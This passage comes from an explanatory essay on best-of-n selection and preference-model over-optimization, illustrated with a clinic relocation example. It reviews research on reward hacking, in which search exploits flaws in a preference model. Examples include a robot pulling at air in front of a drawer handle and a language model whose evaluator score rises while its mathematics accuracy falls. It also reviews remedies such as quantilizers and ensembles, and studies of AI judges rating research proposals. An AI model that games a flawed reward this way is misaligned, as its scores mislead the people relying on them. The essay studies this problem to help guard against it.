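where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, let u be the share of all possible plans that a given plan outscores. For a plan drawn at random, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner, u has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives the formula.

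The result is 2.05 for 20 candidates, 4.55 for 256 and 5.91 for 1,000. It grows slowly, but as candidates are added, the winner tends to come from a smaller and smaller top fraction of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1%. Held-out accuracy is an average over the whole range of scores, so a model can have excellent held-out accuracy and still be badly wrong about that top 1%.

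Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a system can produce just two answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when candidates rarely repeat, as is normal for long written plans.

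The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so a large "gold" preference model stood in for people, and its score counted as the true value. The researchers trained smaller preference models on 90,000 of its comparisons, used them to select answers, and checked what the gold model made of the winners. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

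gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how much selection gains at the start, and β how quickly errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at about 150 candidates and disappears only at about 24 million, so the benefit of best-of-n selection can decline gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger preference models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models hardly beat chance.

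### When more candidates make things worse

Later work has shown that true value can keep rising, although the 2022 curves suggested that it always falls in the end. The outcome depends on the kind of errors the preference model makes, especially its rare large ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are uncommon but less rare. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, selecting for higher scores keeps raising true value. If they are heavy-tailed, an extreme score nearly always comes from one huge error, and the selected items are no better on average than unselected ones. Scores from the two preference models the researchers examined looked mostly light-tailed. However, their proofs that true value keeps rising assume that errors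 are independent of true value, and they warned that real errors probably are not.

Gui and colleagues show that if a model's errors are largest for the worst candidates, best-of-n selection can do worse than random choice, even when the errors follow a bell curve. For example, a preference model might score conventional relocation plans quite accurately but reckless ones erratically. Most reckless plans would still score badly, but with enough of them, one would probably get the highest score. In one simulated failure of this kind, the model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

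Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 preference models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidate answers per question. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the answers scored in the top eighth were better than average. All six exceptions were in the same programming task. One of those six models did best when choosing between two candidates and got worse with more. For three others, selecting by score did harm with any number of candidates, and picking the top-scored of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. One of the three has 340 billion parameters, so even a very large model can fail this way. Another was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, a type whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, but the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether good or bad answers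 get the highest scores.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of true value as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The 65 combinations show that this pattern need not appear with the numbers of candidates people commonly use, but they can't rule it out entirely. A flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 is very hard to detect in a test with 32 candidates.

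How many candidates are too many also depends on how accurate the model is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the shortfall from the best achievable result is at most roughly

C/n + √n × ε

where ε is the typical size of the model's errors and C is larger when good answers are rarer among the drafts. (The full version also has constants and a logarithm.) Extra candidates make it likelier that the set includes a good answer, so C/n shrinks, but they also give the errors more chances to decide the winner, so √n × ε grows. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n selection really does lose about that much. In their experiments, a small language model answered school mathematics problems and a preference model chose among 8,192 answers to each. The weakest preference model, with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6%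 compared with no selection. The largest, with 7 billion, raised it by 13.1%.

More human comparisons allow more search, but the returns diminish steeply. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Once the divergence passes about log M, more search brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The rule closely fitted the paper's experiments, although they again used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people.

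### Goodhart in the Planner

These experiments all concerned answers to questions, but Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied plans for simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it draws 256 random variations on what the cloned policy would do next. A preference model, trained on comparisons made by people or a simulated judge, scores each variation. The robot carries out the first movement of the variations' weighted average, then plans again from its new position.

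A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the planner favors high-scoring plans. At a high temperature, all 256 plans count about equally, while at a low one, nearly all the weight goes to the plan with the highest score. In the main experiments, the planner predicted each plan's results with the simulator itself, so it made no forecasting errors. Bakshi and Bose also ran it with a perfect scorer that used the true values, which let them separate the preference model's mistakes from the other drawbacks of planning this way.

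Their central result limits how far a choice can fall short of its promise:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ_e × s

Both gains are measured against picking a candidate at random. The predicted gain is the improvement in score, and the true gain is the improvement in true value, expressed in the same units. σ_e is the spread (standard deviation) of the model's errors over the candidates. An error that raises every score equally does no harm, because it changes no choice. The number s measures how far the selection departs from treating all candidates alike. If the planner keeps the best k of N plans and weights them equally,

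s = √(N/k − 1)

When k of N candidate plans are kept, each kept plan's weight rises from 1 to N/k, and each discarded plan's weight falls to 0. The standard deviation of these new weights is s. The gap between predicted and true gain is the average, over all N candidates, of the model's error on each plan times that plan's change in weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gap can't exceed the standard deviation of the errors times s.

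With 256 plans, keeping the best half gives s = 1 and taking the single best gives s = √255, or about 16, so the worst-case damage is about 16 times as large. The predicted gain grows much less. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and σ_e is 0.5, so that scores and true values have a correlation of about 0.87.

| Plans kept out of 256 | s | Predicted gain | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
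|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 1.95 | 1.94 | about 0 |
| 1 | 15.97 | 2.83 | 7.98 | −5.15 |

The same model can therefore guarantee that a shortlist of 64 is better than average without guaranteeing anything useful about its first choice. Adding candidates weakens the guarantee for the first choice, because the highest of n bell-curve scores grows only as about √(2 log n), while the largest possible shortfall grows as √(n − 1). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the first of these growth rates, a standard result, in its analysis of best-of-n selection. For the clinic manager, s is 1.5 when cutting twenty plans to six and 4.4 when taking only the top one.

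The worst case, where nearly all the error falls on the top-scoring plan, is extreme. If the errors were independent bell-curve noise, that plan would still be the best bet. But the manager rarely knows that they are, and plans that rely on an imaginary grant come close to the worst case.

Bakshi and Bose also proved that if the spread of the errors is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no way of choosing can guarantee any gain over picking at random. The predicted gain can't exceed s times the spread of the scores, so the possible shortfall always cancels it. If the errors have a smaller spread than the scores, some gain is certain, and the best guarantee comes from weighting each plan by how far its score exceeds a cut-off. How hard to search therefore depends on the size of the errors. For example, twenty clinic plans whose scores all lie within the model's usual margin of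 error should be treated as tied.

### What happened to the robots

In one task, a robot had to open a drawer, and the cloned policy succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. One of the authors then compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which clip had the higher true value. When the author picked a winner, the choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. A preference model trained on these comparisons reached a held-out accuracy of 0.97, though this figure is rough because only about 30 pairs were available to measure each model's accuracy. When the planner searched hard for plans that this model scored highly, the drawer opened in 0 of 20 runs. The robot pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle.

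The model seems to fail because the author could not decide 55 of the 300 comparisons. Without them, it had little information about how to order plans of similar quality, which is where preference models are weakest. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they instead dropped 55 pairs at random, it also succeeded in 6. When they kept only the pairs the author had decided and corrected their order, it succeeded in none. A hard search soon leaves the planner choosing among plans of similar quality, so it needs the comparisons that people find hardest to make.

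A second preference model, trained on 500 comparisons from a simulated judge, had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but on the planner's 256 proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true value. A model for a hopping robot showed the opposite pattern. Its correlation with the true reward was just 0.08 at single moments in its training data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. Neither model's performance on familiar data predicted how well it would rank the planner's proposals.

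A rising score is not a reliable warning sign either. With the 500 simulated comparisons, hard search sharply raised the score of the robot's actual behaviour but lowered its true value, because the arm had moved into a corner that the model overrated. With the human comparisons, the score fell along with the true value. Each plan scored well when the planner chose it, but worse once the robot had moved and planned again.

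Search did help in some cases. On a window-opening task, hard search raised the true value from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of comparisons. On the drawer task, the model began to help at about 1,200 simulated comparisons, and hard search was safe with 2,000 but not with 500. On a plate-sliding task, even 2,000 were too few, and the true value fell from 977 to 319. Plain best-of-n selection also depended on the amount of data. With a model trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 or more actions gave worse results than taking one at random in both the drawer and plate tasks, but with 2,000 it did better than random for every number of actions tested.

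On the hopping robot, even the perfect scorer did worse under hard search, so errors in the preference model can't explain the whole loss there. The evidence is also limited because the experiments used simulations and small neural networks, only two people supplied the comparisons for the drawer and plate tasks, and most results are averages of ten runs. A robot also makes a new choice 150 or 200 times in each run, which gives it many chances to reach a state where the model is badly wrong, while the clinic moves only once. The bound applies to any set of candidates, but the losses may be larger or smaller for written plans.

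### Remedies and where each one fails

Bakshi and Bose tested several remedies on the same tasks. The figures below are true values, and the drawer task also shows successful runs in brackets. The cheetah is a simulated running robot whose preference model learned from 2,000 crowdworkers' comparisons.

| Method | Cheetah | Drawer, 500 simulated comparisons | Drawer, 300 human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
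| Cloned policy without the planner | 412 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, one model | 262 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) |
| Gentle search, one model | 480 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) |
| Search calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) |

An ensemble is a group of preference models trained separately for the same job. The cautious version averages their scores and subtracts a penalty where the scores differ. It worked when the arm moved into places not covered by the models' training data, because their scores differed there. It failed with the human comparisons because all five models made the same mistake. Across the tasks, disagreement within the ensemble understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

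Other research also finds limits to combining models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when m models are combined, the loss from their independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, but any bias they share remains. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several real cases in which ensembles did not prevent language models from exploiting flaws in a preference model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators at once eventually became less accurate at mathematics while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

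Gentler search means considering fewer candidates or giving less weight to the highest scores. It limits every kind of error, including shared ones, but it also reduces the gains when the model is good. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum number of candidates for each risky combination and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, this raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was less than one point. But they needed to know which answers were correct to choose the maximum.

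Huang and colleagues propose a gentler rule that gives each answer a chance in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. With their weakest preference model, this turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, and with the largest it did about as well as best-of-n selection. Its guarantee does not weaken as the number of candidates grows. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of the search to how the highest scores are distributed, searching harder when they look light-tailed. This method needs no correct answers. But Gui and colleagues did worse than chance when they tried to predict trouble from the spread of the scores alone, though they did not test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

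A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the main guarantee, which is that the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if you picked at random from all the candidates, because no candidate's chance of selection rises by more than that factor. In the grant example, 0.5% of the 500 plans rely on the grant. If the manager draws one of the top 50 at random, her chance of getting such a plan is 5%, compared with 92% if she takes the top one. The online essay *when to use quantilization* explains why no other rule achieves a higher expected score for a given limit on how much any candidate's chance may rise.

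The guarantee depends on disastrous plans being rare among the drafts. If one ordinary plan in ten would be disastrous, drawing from the top tenth guarantees nothing. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and small risks add up over many choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and warns that drawing from a smaller fraction will seem to improve results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A manager also wouldn't naturally pick from a shortlist by drawing lots. If she reads the 50 plans and chooses her favourite, the guarantee no longer holds. She will do better than a random draw if she checks whether the grant exists, but worse if she rates the plan highly because the grant is generous, as the model did.

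Calibration measures how trustworthy the scores are on the planner's own proposals before deciding how hard to search. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of proposals by true value and counted the share c that the preference model put in the same order. Under bell-curve assumptions, the correlation between scores and true values is then

ρ = sin(π × (c − ½))

If the model gets half the pairs right, the estimated correlation is 0 and the planner doesn't search at all. If it gets 75% right, the estimate is 0.71. The planner uses the estimate to calculate the likely spread of the errors, then uses the theorem to limit how hard it searches. With 100 pairs, the estimate is rough. If the model gets 60% right, the range within one standard error is about 0.16 to 0.45.

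Calibration was the safest remedy in the trials, with 50 successes in 50 runs on the drawer task for both sets of comparisons. But it never beat the cloned policy there, and with the human comparisons it succeeded by not searching. It also missed some of the available gain on the window task. The true ranking came from the simulator, which nobody has in practice. When the author whose choices had trained the model also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It succeeded in all 10 with the other author's rankings, as did a version that corrected the first author's rankings for the many pairs marked as ties. A clinic manager who wants to test a preference model should therefore ask someone who did not help to train it. For a single set of twenty plans, she might as well have that person read them all, so calibration makes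 sense mainly for a model she will use repeatedly.

Collecting comparisons of the behaviour that the search produces helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a preference model on 250 of their 500 simulated comparisons, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 to compare the resulting behaviour. Hard search on the drawer task then reached 834, against 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original data, although it still failed in 2 of 10 runs. Combined with a cautious ensemble, it reached 975 and succeeded in every run. That was better than the cloned policy and about as good as training on 2,000 ordinary comparisons. They tried this on only one task, with a simulated judge that could see the true values. Human comparisons would help in the same way only with flaws that people notice, so the manager would first have to find out that the grant does not exist.

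## How well do current models judge real written plans?

Most of the evidence on how AI judges handle real written plans comes from research proposals. Proposals describe what a team would do and what it hopes to learn, and experts routinely read them to decide which work to start. In some published studies, AI judges do barely better than chance at picking the proposal that experts prefer, while in others they agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. Much of the difference comes from how often the experts agree and how the researchers chose the pairs of proposals to compare.

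### How TASTE was made

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted 93 proposals pitched by researchers to a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then drafted 80 proposals per question. An AI grader kept the best of every four, and an AI agent, with some human guidance, chose three of the remaining twenty. After a final polish, there were 135 proposals for 45 questions, with each proposal a few hundred words long. One proposal was to compare attackers who know only the rules of a monitoring system with attackers who have also seen records of its operation.

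Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged the proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher), and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

The original scores were a poor standard for testing anything. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. Disagreement on that scale limits how well any AI judge can appear to do. Suppose a share p of researchers prefer proposal A to proposal B. Two researchers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible judge always names the majority's favourite, so it matches a single researcher with probability p or 1 − p, whichever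 is larger. If researchers agree with each other at an average rate a over many pairs, the best possible judge can match one of them at a rate of at most

½ + ½ × √(2a − 1)

For a = 0.53 the limit is about 62%. A perfect judge would have looked mediocre on the original scores.

Baig and colleagues therefore looked for labels that other researchers would confirm. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement across all revised scores was 49%. Agreement was 59% for scores held with strong confidence before discussion. It was clearly better than chance only for scores that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence, where researchers outside that discussion agreed 68% of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores did not have the same effect, so the conversation itself seems to have helped.

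The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This raised agreement to 83% for proposals answering the same question, but that figure was estimated from only 18 comparisons. To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions, using each proposal at most ten times. The finished test has 92 pairs, 74 of them across different questions. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with 77% of the labels, which implies that a perfect judge would agree with at most about 87%.

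The 77% is uncertain. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and the estimate falls to about 70% without the four most frequent proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Transcripts of the discussions help explain why experts disagree so much. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about earlier work. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Careful reading would prevent only the misreadings. A reader usually can't tell from the proposal whether someone has already done the work or whether the technique will carry over.

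### What the models scored

Nineteen models judged the pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 59%. GPT-5.6-sol got 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

Random guessing could produce nearly the same table. If nineteen people tossed a coin for each of 92 pairs, the luckiest would get about 60% right on average and the unluckiest about 40%. The nineteen models averaged 52%. The comparison is rough, because models may make the same mistakes and many pairs share a proposal, but it is a reason not to give the models' ranking much weight.

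Some results suggest a real but limited ability to judge plans. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it reached 69% when it could see the questions. Kimi K3 reached 66% on the same pairs. If nineteen judges guessed at random on that many pairs, the best score among them would average about 61%.

The clinic manager's twenty plans all answer the same request. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers only 31% of the time when it could see the question, and most other models also did worse than chance. The models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions saying that all the proposals answered it well enough and that they should judge the content instead. Yet 42% of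 the models' written justifications on these pairs relied on fit to the question, against 5% on pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, but Fable 5 still reached only 47%.

A relocation plan for the clinic deserves a low score if it ignores the date the lease ends, however good the rest of it is. But once the manager has removed plans that don't fit her request, a judge that still rewards fit may rank a plan that repeats her wording above one that solves her problem. She could rerun the comparison without giving the judge her original request and see which results change.

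Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. Low scores on TASTE do not mean that current models are bad at research. In a test of designing experiments and interpreting their results, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score in less than half the computing time. In that test, the model could run an experiment, look at the outcome and try again, whereas a judge of proposals has only the text.

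Changing the prompt also changed the scores, though with 92 pairs many of these changes could be noise. Baig and colleagues normally asked each model to predict what a particular researcher would prefer. When they asked for the model's own preference instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 65% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 35%. Examples may mislead models because, judging from the written justifications, models often picked up crude rules about which techniques a given researcher liked and applied those instead of weighing the proposal.

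The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because the researchers whose scores produced the 77% had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Researchers who judged alone agreed with each other no more than the models agreed with the labels. Even experts who choose carefully can disagree widely with their colleagues. Before building the test, the team picked its two favourites from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them anonymously in a real selection round for the fellowship. They placed 37th and last out of 74.

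### Thousands of scientists and their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and gives tighter estimates. The team invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in their papers. Each scientist saw five hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

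A hypothesis is shorter than a plan and leaves out most of what can go wrong when the plan is carried out. But these raters judged ideas about problems they had worked on themselves, so they were more likely than TASTE's researchers to know about earlier work.

Bao and colleagues gave three AI judges the same instructions as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The judge that could search the web did best, and agreement was highest on probability of being true. The team then paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently for novelty. On 5,000 pairs, the judges were near chance when they scored each hypothesis separately. When they compared the two directly, they picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 53% to 61% of the time.

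With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the better judges clearly beat chance. They were 2025 models, and newer ones might do better, but TASTE gives little sign of rapid improvement.

Comparing plans directly probably worked better than scoring them separately because it breaks near-ties in the scores, but a ranking based on these comparisons would still be poor.

A scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis depends partly on the scientist, so a judge that sees only the text lacks some of the information needed to predict it. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower on novelty, feasibility and probability.

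### Why some judges score higher

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the best figures for general models choosing between full proposals in *Ideation Arena*. They gave 14 language models and a set of research agents the titles and abstracts of the works that a real computer science paper had cited, and asked each for a new research idea. The agents are programs that take a language model through several rounds of drafting and revision. In more than 6,000 comparisons, 105 computer scientists chose between two of the proposals without knowing which systems had written them. They could also call a tie or mark both as bad.

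The team then tested 14 models as judges. The models agreed with the experts on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time. They had particular trouble judging feasibility, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fail to notice when a plausible-looking proposal rests on weak methods.

The best judge's figure was well above 56.8%, the rate at which experts agreed with each other on overall quality, but the two figures cannot be comparable. If experts agree only 56.8% of the time, the formula above limits even a perfect judge to about 68%. The likely explanation is that the team counted ties as half a vote for each side. Its other measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. In a simple choice between two equally popular options, an alpha of 0.61 would correspond to about 80% agreement. The 56.8% figure therefore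 probably understates how consistent the experts were, and makes the judges look better by comparison than they should.

Judges may also have found *Ideation Arena* easier than TASTE because its proposals came from different systems, some much stronger than others, whereas Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every TASTE pair. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 had a chess-style rating of about 1,100 when it worked alone and about 1,277 inside the best agent. That gap implies that experts would choose the agent's proposal about 73% of the time. A judge could match the experts' choices that often by recognising the agent's style and always choosing it, without assessing the ideas. There is no evidence that the judges did this, but it is a real possibility, given the earlier finding that judges spot right answers more easily when a stronger model wrote them. Judges would not have this clue if one system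 drafted all the candidates, as with the clinic manager's.

Two other studies report AI judges that agree with experts at least as much as the experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro*, the AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the judge matched experts 68% of the time, while experts matched each other 58% of the time.

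A correlation of 0.59 is nearly the same result as an accuracy of 68%. If scores follow a bell curve, a judge with that correlation puts about 70% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. By the same conversion, the 0.35 correlation that limited Bao and colleagues' judges corresponds to about 61%.

A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without having unusual insight. Each expert's verdict combines a view that colleagues share with that expert's own tastes and mistakes. A judge that predicts only the shared view will match each expert more often than another expert does, because the other expert has different tastes and makes different mistakes. When experts agree 58% of the time, a perfect judge would match them 70% of the time, so a judge at 68% has almost no room to improve on that measure. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE, much further below that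 test's limit of about 87%. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, since TASTE excludes most of the disputed pairs and its remaining labels often depend on specialist knowledge.

Training on experts' own choices seems to help more than picking a better general model. Bao and colleagues trained a preference model on their survey, starting from the open model Qwen3-14B. They used the usual score-difference formula for preference models, with an addition that pushed two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more. The new model outperformed the leading judge models by up to 27%, and its predictions matched scientists' choices more closely than reviewers agreed with each other.

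The weak results of prompted judges therefore do not show that expert preferences are unpredictable. But the model was trained and tested on the same kind of data, scientists' ratings of hypotheses drawn from their own papers. Versions trained on one quality did poorly on others, as Meta's safety model did on helpfulness. A clinic has no survey of 5,000 relocation experts to train on, and a model trained on what biologists find novel would not replace one.

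### Discarding the worst proposals

None of these studies directly tested a screen that discards the worst proposals and keeps the rest. The statistical model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how well each judge would do this. Converting accuracy on TASTE's pairs to a correlation requires a separate calculation, because the two scores in each pair differ by at least two points, or about 2.1 standard deviations of the researchers' scores. Getting 60% of such pairs right corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17, and the researchers' 77% corresponds to about 0.44.

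The table below shows what would happen if the manager discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of a large set of plans. As before, an excellent plan is two standard deviations above average and an awful one is two below.

| Judge | Approximate correlation with an expert's score | Excellent plan discarded | Awful plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Best model on TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | 0.17 | 15% | 63% |
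| Best prompted judge of hypotheses (Bao and colleagues) | 0.35 | 7% | 49% |
| Another researcher on TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | 0.44 | 4% | 41% |
| *InsightPro* judge | 0.59 | 1% | 27% |
| Best judge in *Ideation Arena* (Chen and colleagues) | 0.65 | under 1% | 20% |

These figures treat one expert's score as the true value and assume that every distribution is a bell curve. The last row also treats the reported agreement as if there had been no ties, and it would be too favourable if the judge had relied on recognising the stronger systems. The TASTE row is very uncertain, because the correlation would be zero if the true accuracy were 50% and about 0.33 if it were 70%.

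Even so, the differences matter for a manager deciding how much to delegate. A judge like the one in *InsightPro* could safely remove a quarter of the proposals, while one that performs as Fable 5 did on TASTE would reject about one excellent proposal in seven and still keep most of the awful ones. No judge in the table would be accurate enough to rank the good proposals. A judge with a correlation of 0.59 would correctly order two proposals half a standard deviation apart about 60% of the time.

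TASTE is the most worrying result for screening because the proposals in each pair differ widely in quality. If a researcher gave one proposal a 2, which the instructions describe as weak for a human, they gave the other at least a 4, the level of a junior researcher on a good day. In Meta's figures, accuracy rose to 94.3% when people saw a large difference in safety between two replies, but on TASTE the best model did little better than chance at gaps that experts considered large. This is probably because an unsafe reply usually contains something visibly unsafe, while a weak research proposal may read just as well as a strong one.

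The AI grader and the agent cut 80 drafts per question to three before any researcher saw them, which may have removed the most obvious failures. A judge that cannot rank the remaining proposals may still have been good at filtering out worse drafts. Even so, about half of the researchers' scores were 1 or 2, and only 14% were 4 or 5. The team never had people score a sample of the rejected drafts, so it is unknown whether those were worse.

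There is also the question of whether the proposals that experts prefer lead to better research, which none of these comparisons can settle.

### Biases that a manager can check for

AI judges often change their verdicts when the order of two proposals changes. TASTE swapped the order of every pair and measured how far each model's stated probability moved. It also gave models the same pair twice in the same order to measure how much their answers varied without a swap.

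| Model | Average change when the order is swapped | Average change when the order stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 points | 4 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 12 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 points | 16 points |

Much of what looks like a preference for the first or last proposal is therefore plain inconsistency. Swapping the order and averaging the two answers removes the effect of position but leaves most of the random variation, which takes more repetitions to average out. Models that changed their answers most when the order changed also tended to be less accurate, even after Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. A manager can check a judge for this without human labels by swapping two clinic plans and seeing how much its preference changes. If it moves by 25 points, the judge isn't reliable enough for close cases.

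Wording has a similar effect. Bao and colleagues found that judges changed their preferences when the same question was put in logically equivalent terms.

Judges that score one plan at a time have a different problem. In the scientists' survey, AI ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores widened the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale. With such a judge, a fixed cut-off might discard nothing, and even discarding a set share of the plans would mean choosing arbitrarily among those with the same score.

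The judges also favoured machine-written ideas. For novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this difference in the scientists' ratings. If the clinic's head nurse adds a plan she wrote to the twenty, an AI judge may mark it down for being less like the others. The manager could have one model rewrite every plan in the same format before scoring, but this would not remove a preference for the kind of idea a model tends to produce.

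This is a preference for AI writing in general, since the hypotheses came from 26 different models. A judge might also favour its own model family, but that cannot explain the poor scores on TASTE, because Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal and still scored only 45% when judging them. Length cannot explain much there either, because the team had compressed every proposal to a similar size. Both model family and length could matter in an ordinary set of candidate plans, where one plan may be two pages and another ten, and the judge may be from the same family as the model that drafted some of them.

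Judges may also give the wrong weight to qualities that they can recognise. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each of 92 pairs was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83, while their judgments of novelty had almost no influence. Yet the researchers' choices correlated more strongly with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) than with their judgments of importance (0.07 to 0.23). The team found this pattern after the fact and in a small sample, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds, a manager may do better to ask a judge several narrow questions and decide for herself how much weight to give each answer.

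## Are the plans people prefer the ones that help them?

A preference model with perfect held-out accuracy would show the clinic manager which plan people would choose after reading the descriptions. But people might later regret that choice, and another plan might do them more good. Suppose the patients choose the single-night move because the clinic wouldn't have to close. A month later, many regret it because the staff still can't find half the records. The vaccine fridge was also unplugged for six hours that night. Nobody noticed, so the patients don't complain about their vaccinations, even though these protect them less well than they should.

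The plan people choose after reading descriptions may differ from the one they approve of after living with the result, and both may differ from the one that best serves their goals. Preference models are usually trained on comparisons of descriptions, which record only what people choose on reading.

### A Good Plan is Hard to Find

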